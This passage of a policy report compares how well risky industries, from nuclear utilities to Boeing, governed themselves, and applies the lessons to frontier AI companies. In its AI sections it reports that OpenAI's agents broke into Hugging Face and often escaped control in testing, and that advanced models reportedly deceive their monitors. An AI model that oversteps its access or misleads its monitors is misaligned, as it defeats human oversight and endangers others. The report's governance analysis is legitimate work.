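| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Scientists raised the alarm and paused their own work | Partly: a small field that published its methods | Yes, NIH could withdraw money | An epidemic, people feared; in fact close to none | Strong, but for credit more than money | Workable rules, which NIH later relaxed |
| Leading pathogen laboratories | Expertise and secure buildings | Rarely, and often years later | Yes, but the main funder wanted the research | A pandemic | Moderate, for grants and prestige | Repeated accidents; a federal funding ban in 2026 |
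| Credit rating agencies | A name they could not afford to lose | Only after borrowers defaulted | Not in practice | A financial crisis | Few rivals, but issuers could switch | Inflated ratings helped cause the 2008 crisis |
| Boeing | Expertise and a long safety record | Crashes, but not design decisions | Yes, but the FAA had delegated most checks | Hundreds of deaths in a crash | Strong, from Airbus | Two crashes killed 346 people |
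| EPA and OSHA programmes | Clean records and management systems | Partly: companies supplied most figures | Yes, through ordinary enforcement | A fire, spill or explosion | Varied | Little sign that regulators had found the safest sites |
| Nuclear utilities after 1979 | Shared losses and peer inspection | Peers and the regulator could, the public could not | Yes, the NRC | A regional disaster | Weak | Better performance, with a near miss at Davis-Besse |
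| Chemical manufacturers after 1989 | A common code | Emissions, but not compliance with the code | Regulators could, but the code did not involve them | Thousands of deaths, as at Bhopal | Strong | No faster cuts in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
| OpenAI | A non-profit mission and board | Seldom, before release | Nobody had routine power to | Possibly global | Intense | Its agents broke into Hugging Face; California sued |
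| Anthropic | Founders' concern and a published policy | Seldom, until METR moved in | Nobody had routine power to | Possibly global | Intense | It held back a model but weakened its promises |

### Conditions that went with success

Only the recombinant DNA scientists and the nuclear utilities governed themselves fairly well, and no serious danger ever tested the scientists' rules. In both cases an outside body could stop the work. But NIH could also have cut off the pathogen research it funded, and the FAA could ground any Boeing aircraft, so that power alone cannot explain the difference. The FAA depended on Boeing to tell it about MCAS, whereas INPO's teams collected their own information inside the plants and NRC inspectors could read what they found. Embedded evaluators at AI companies can learn a great deal but cannot halt anything. Self-governance seems to have worked where outsiders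 had independent information and somebody could act on it.

Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Michael Lenox, drew a similar lesson from several industries. According to the Tuck School of Business, he considers direct penalties the most important condition for effective self-regulation, followed by impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. Effective programmes often use the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

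Small, frequent failures also helped. If 70 reactors each shut down automatically seven times a year, the industry has nearly 500 shutdowns a year, enough to show which plants are getting worse long before one melts down. An aircraft maker or a virus laboratory may have no comparable warning. Small failures are also a useful warning only if they share causes with large ones. The oil company BP's *Sustainability Review 2009* reported that the company's injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, a period in which an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, recounts that federal investigators found BP's managers had measured and rewarded workers' personal safety rather than the safety of the plant.

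Utilities and chemical companies both had a reason to police one another, because an accident at one company hurt the others. After Three Mile Island, support for nuclear power in the United States fell from a high of 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Bhopal did similar damage to the chemical industry's reputation. Yet the chemical industry's code did little to reduce pollution, so shared losses are not enough to make self-policing effective.

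Weak competition made self-governance easier for the utilities. The biologists of 1974 were fierce rivals but still paused, perhaps because each could expect to learn from the journals if another laboratory had carried on. Rivalry is more dangerous when competitors cannot see each other's work.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, which is not in the table, is a success that complicates the comparison. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. It set up the programme, called SUBSAFE, after the USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, and by 2011 it had lost no submarine that SUBSAFE had certified. The Navy ran SUBSAFE itself. The managers responsible for cost and schedule could choose only from designs that a separate technical authority had approved, and a third office enforced the rules. So an institution can police itself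 well if the people who check safety are independent of those responsible for cost and schedule. But the Navy sells nothing, and its own crews and vessels bear most of the harm when a submarine sinks. In the precaution inequality, its own potential loss was therefore close to the whole harm, which is rarely true of a company.

### An earlier comparison of six cases

Loke asked a related question in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021). Loke gathered 20 possible cases, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on whether private actors led, whether the risk fell on third parties, and whether the case involved technology. Six were similar enough to AI and well enough documented to compare. Of these, Loke judged the two most successful to be Asilomar and the attempt by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear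 research from Germany.

Five factors seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- the risk was easy to see;
- the government looked ready to step in;
- the field was small;
- gatekeepers such as journals or large customers supported the effort;
- so did scientists with strong credentials.

In the DNA synthesis industry, for example, four companies controlled 80% of the market, and large drug companies pressed their suppliers to screen orders.

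Loke's second factor matches the credible regulator behind the successes in the table, and Loke concluded that "pure" self-governance hardly exists. But the five factors help to predict whether people will try to govern themselves, not whether the attempt will reduce risk. After Bhopal, the chemical industry faced an obvious danger and the prospect of regulation, and its trade association was a gatekeeper, yet Responsible Care did not make its members cut pollution faster.

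Szilard's success is also doubtful. Aidinoff and Kaiser report in *We've Been Here Before* that his plan to hold back physics papers had no means of enforcement. When fission papers stopped appearing, Soviet physicists took this as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed their government harder to take nuclear weapons seriously.

Loke was cautious about the findings because the cases were few and complicated, and several came from biotechnology. Loke was also wary of inferring causes from a sequence of events. The same caution applies to the nine cases compared here.

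### How far to trust the pattern

Failures leave better records than uneventful successes. Suppose 100 laboratories govern themselves and ten have a serious accident. Historians write about nine of the ten accidents and three of the 90 laboratories without one. A reader of those 12 histories would conclude that 75% of self-governing laboratories failed, when the true figure is 10%.

Industries that police themselves are not typical either. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes only where citizens and governments thought an industry was unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Industries that never lost the public's trust had less reason to write a code, so a collection of codes leaves them out.

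The comparison also depends on when it is made. In 2011, *Changing Business as Usual* cited INPO and the privately employed aviation engineers who approve designs for the FAA as examples of self-policing. The first 737 MAX crash happened seven years later. INPO could also decline, since only one of nine new nuclear companies had joined it by April 2026, according to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*.

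External overseers failed repeatedly too. The FAA overruled its own specialists, the NRC gave Davis-Besse its top rating and two regulators missed Madoff's fraud. Overseers can also do harm. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how American officials used nuclear secrecy after 1945 to silence critics, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence against them. The secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a powerful AI regulator might punish laboratories that fell out of political favour. A fair comparison therefore sets self-governance against the oversight a country can realistically expect.

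Studies of ordinary firms avoid some of these problems because they don't start from famous disasters. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined firms that reported their own violations to regulators and promised to police themselves. Regulators then inspected them less, and the firms' compliance and environmental performance improved, which suggests they deserved the lighter treatment. But an earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean compliance records.

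In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) likewise found that firms with poor records were less likely to keep such promises, and concluded that self-regulation could not replace enforcement. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky reads their results as showing that attention from regulators does more than threats to make firms keep their promises.

These studies rule out the claim that self-governance usually fails, and nobody could estimate a failure rate from nine well-known cases. The evidence about how particular arrangements broke down is stronger, because it comes from emails, inspections and accident reports and doesn't depend on how many successes went unrecorded. Boeing's representatives kept the simulator result from the FAA, for example, and that would be true however well other manufacturers had behaved. It is reasonable to conclude that a good reputation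 doesn't reliably lead an institution to disclose bad news, and that a regulator which relies on the institution for information may not notice when its trust has become misplaced.

### The five grounds for trust

Expertise has the most support of the five grounds for trusting an institution. Biologists wrote workable rules, and experienced nuclear staff made good inspectors. But Boeing's engineers were also experts, and some of them knew about the danger. The cases support using an industry's experts to write rules and to inspect companies other than their own.

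Having a reputation to lose can make an institution careful about harms that are frequent, easy to trace and smaller than the institution's value. The rating agencies had as much to lose as almost any business, but they still inflated their ratings because the profit came sooner than the punishment.

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety than the 3/*n* calculation alone suggests, but mainly when someone outside the institution has kept it. The compliance records in Toffel and Short's study predicted improvement, and government inspectors presumably wrote much of those records. But a good record can still mislead when the danger is rare. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, BP's offshore record in the Gulf of Mexico was reportedly excellent in the years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people.

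Character visibly affected what people volunteered to give up or disclose. Biologists gave up experiments they wanted to do, and Anthropic disclosed its models' intrusions. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because the model had failed internal safety tests, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Such choices are good evidence about the people who make them, but much weaker evidence about a company after its leaders change or its investors grow impatient. Good intentions also did not help OpenAI's staff recognise the alarm in June.

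Using outsiders costs money, but often not much. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million for 104 reactors, or less than $1 million each, and it matched industry salaries so that it could hire people who understood the plants. Poorly chosen checks waste more, as OSHA found when it spent weeks of staff time admitting sites that it then exempted from inspection. The cases support designing oversight carefully and funding it properly more than they support doing without it.

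### Where frontier developers stand

The companies building the most powerful AI resemble the successes in some ways. The field is small enough for its leaders to know one another, and six executives could sign the White House accord at one lunch. The break-in at Hugging Face made the risk easy to see. Amodei, Altman and Musk have asked for time to let safety catch up, although the Associated Press reports that Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg have played down the danger of runaway AI. Live Science describes the companies as hostages of one another, since one serious accident could ruin public trust in all of them.

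It is less clear whether they have a credible regulator behind them. Rost wrote in April 2026 that no institution could force a frontier laboratory to delay or withdraw a model. In July, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described a recent shutdown of the model Fable 5 as proof that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. But in September, the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, whose author sits on an INPO advisory board, argued that the government seemed to have lost the ability to intervene credibly.

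These views are compatible, because a government can have the power to shut down a model in an emergency but lack inspectors who would know when to use it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break the accord's public promises. That would help most with specific promises, but each company writes its own standards and so decides how specific they are.

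AI companies have plenty of small failures to learn from. California counts more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing, and an inspection body could use such incidents as INPO uses reactor shutdowns. But most of them happen inside the company, and even the company may find them increasingly hard to notice. Unlike reactors, the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

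METR's presence inside Anthropic is a promising start on outside inspection, though Anthropic chose METR itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models while they run, found industry self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest of four scenarios. Three of the mechanisms could not work in that scenario because each needs a trusted third party to vouch for the results. This finding follows partly from how the paper defines self-regulation, and the paper acknowledges that an industry that set up independent auditors could do better.

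AI developers compete much more fiercely than utilities did. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this competition and other pressures distort developers' decisions more than the chance that they couldn't afford to compensate victims. Trout doubts that Altman or Musk would behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and thinks competition encourages developers to fix faults that customers notice and neglect rare catastrophes. Competition also makes peer inspection awkward, since few companies want to lend their best engineers to a rival.

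The possible harm exceeds what any of these companies could lose, even at their present size. If a company worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic expected to be worth when it went public, caused a disaster that killed a million people, the harm would be $10 trillion at $10 million a life. If outsiders would trace the disaster to the company half the time, the company's incentive to prevent it would be 7.5% of society's. That is higher than the 1% in the earlier example, but the company would still turn down most of the precautions worth taking. In the very worst case, it would pay nothing. One expert wrote in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer whose AI caused human extinction would not be held liable for anyone's death.

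Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. One developer's accident would then cost the others money, and the insurer would have reason to inspect them all, much as the nuclear industry's insurer uses INPO's ratings. But Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion in commercial cover, or 0.2% of the harm in the example.
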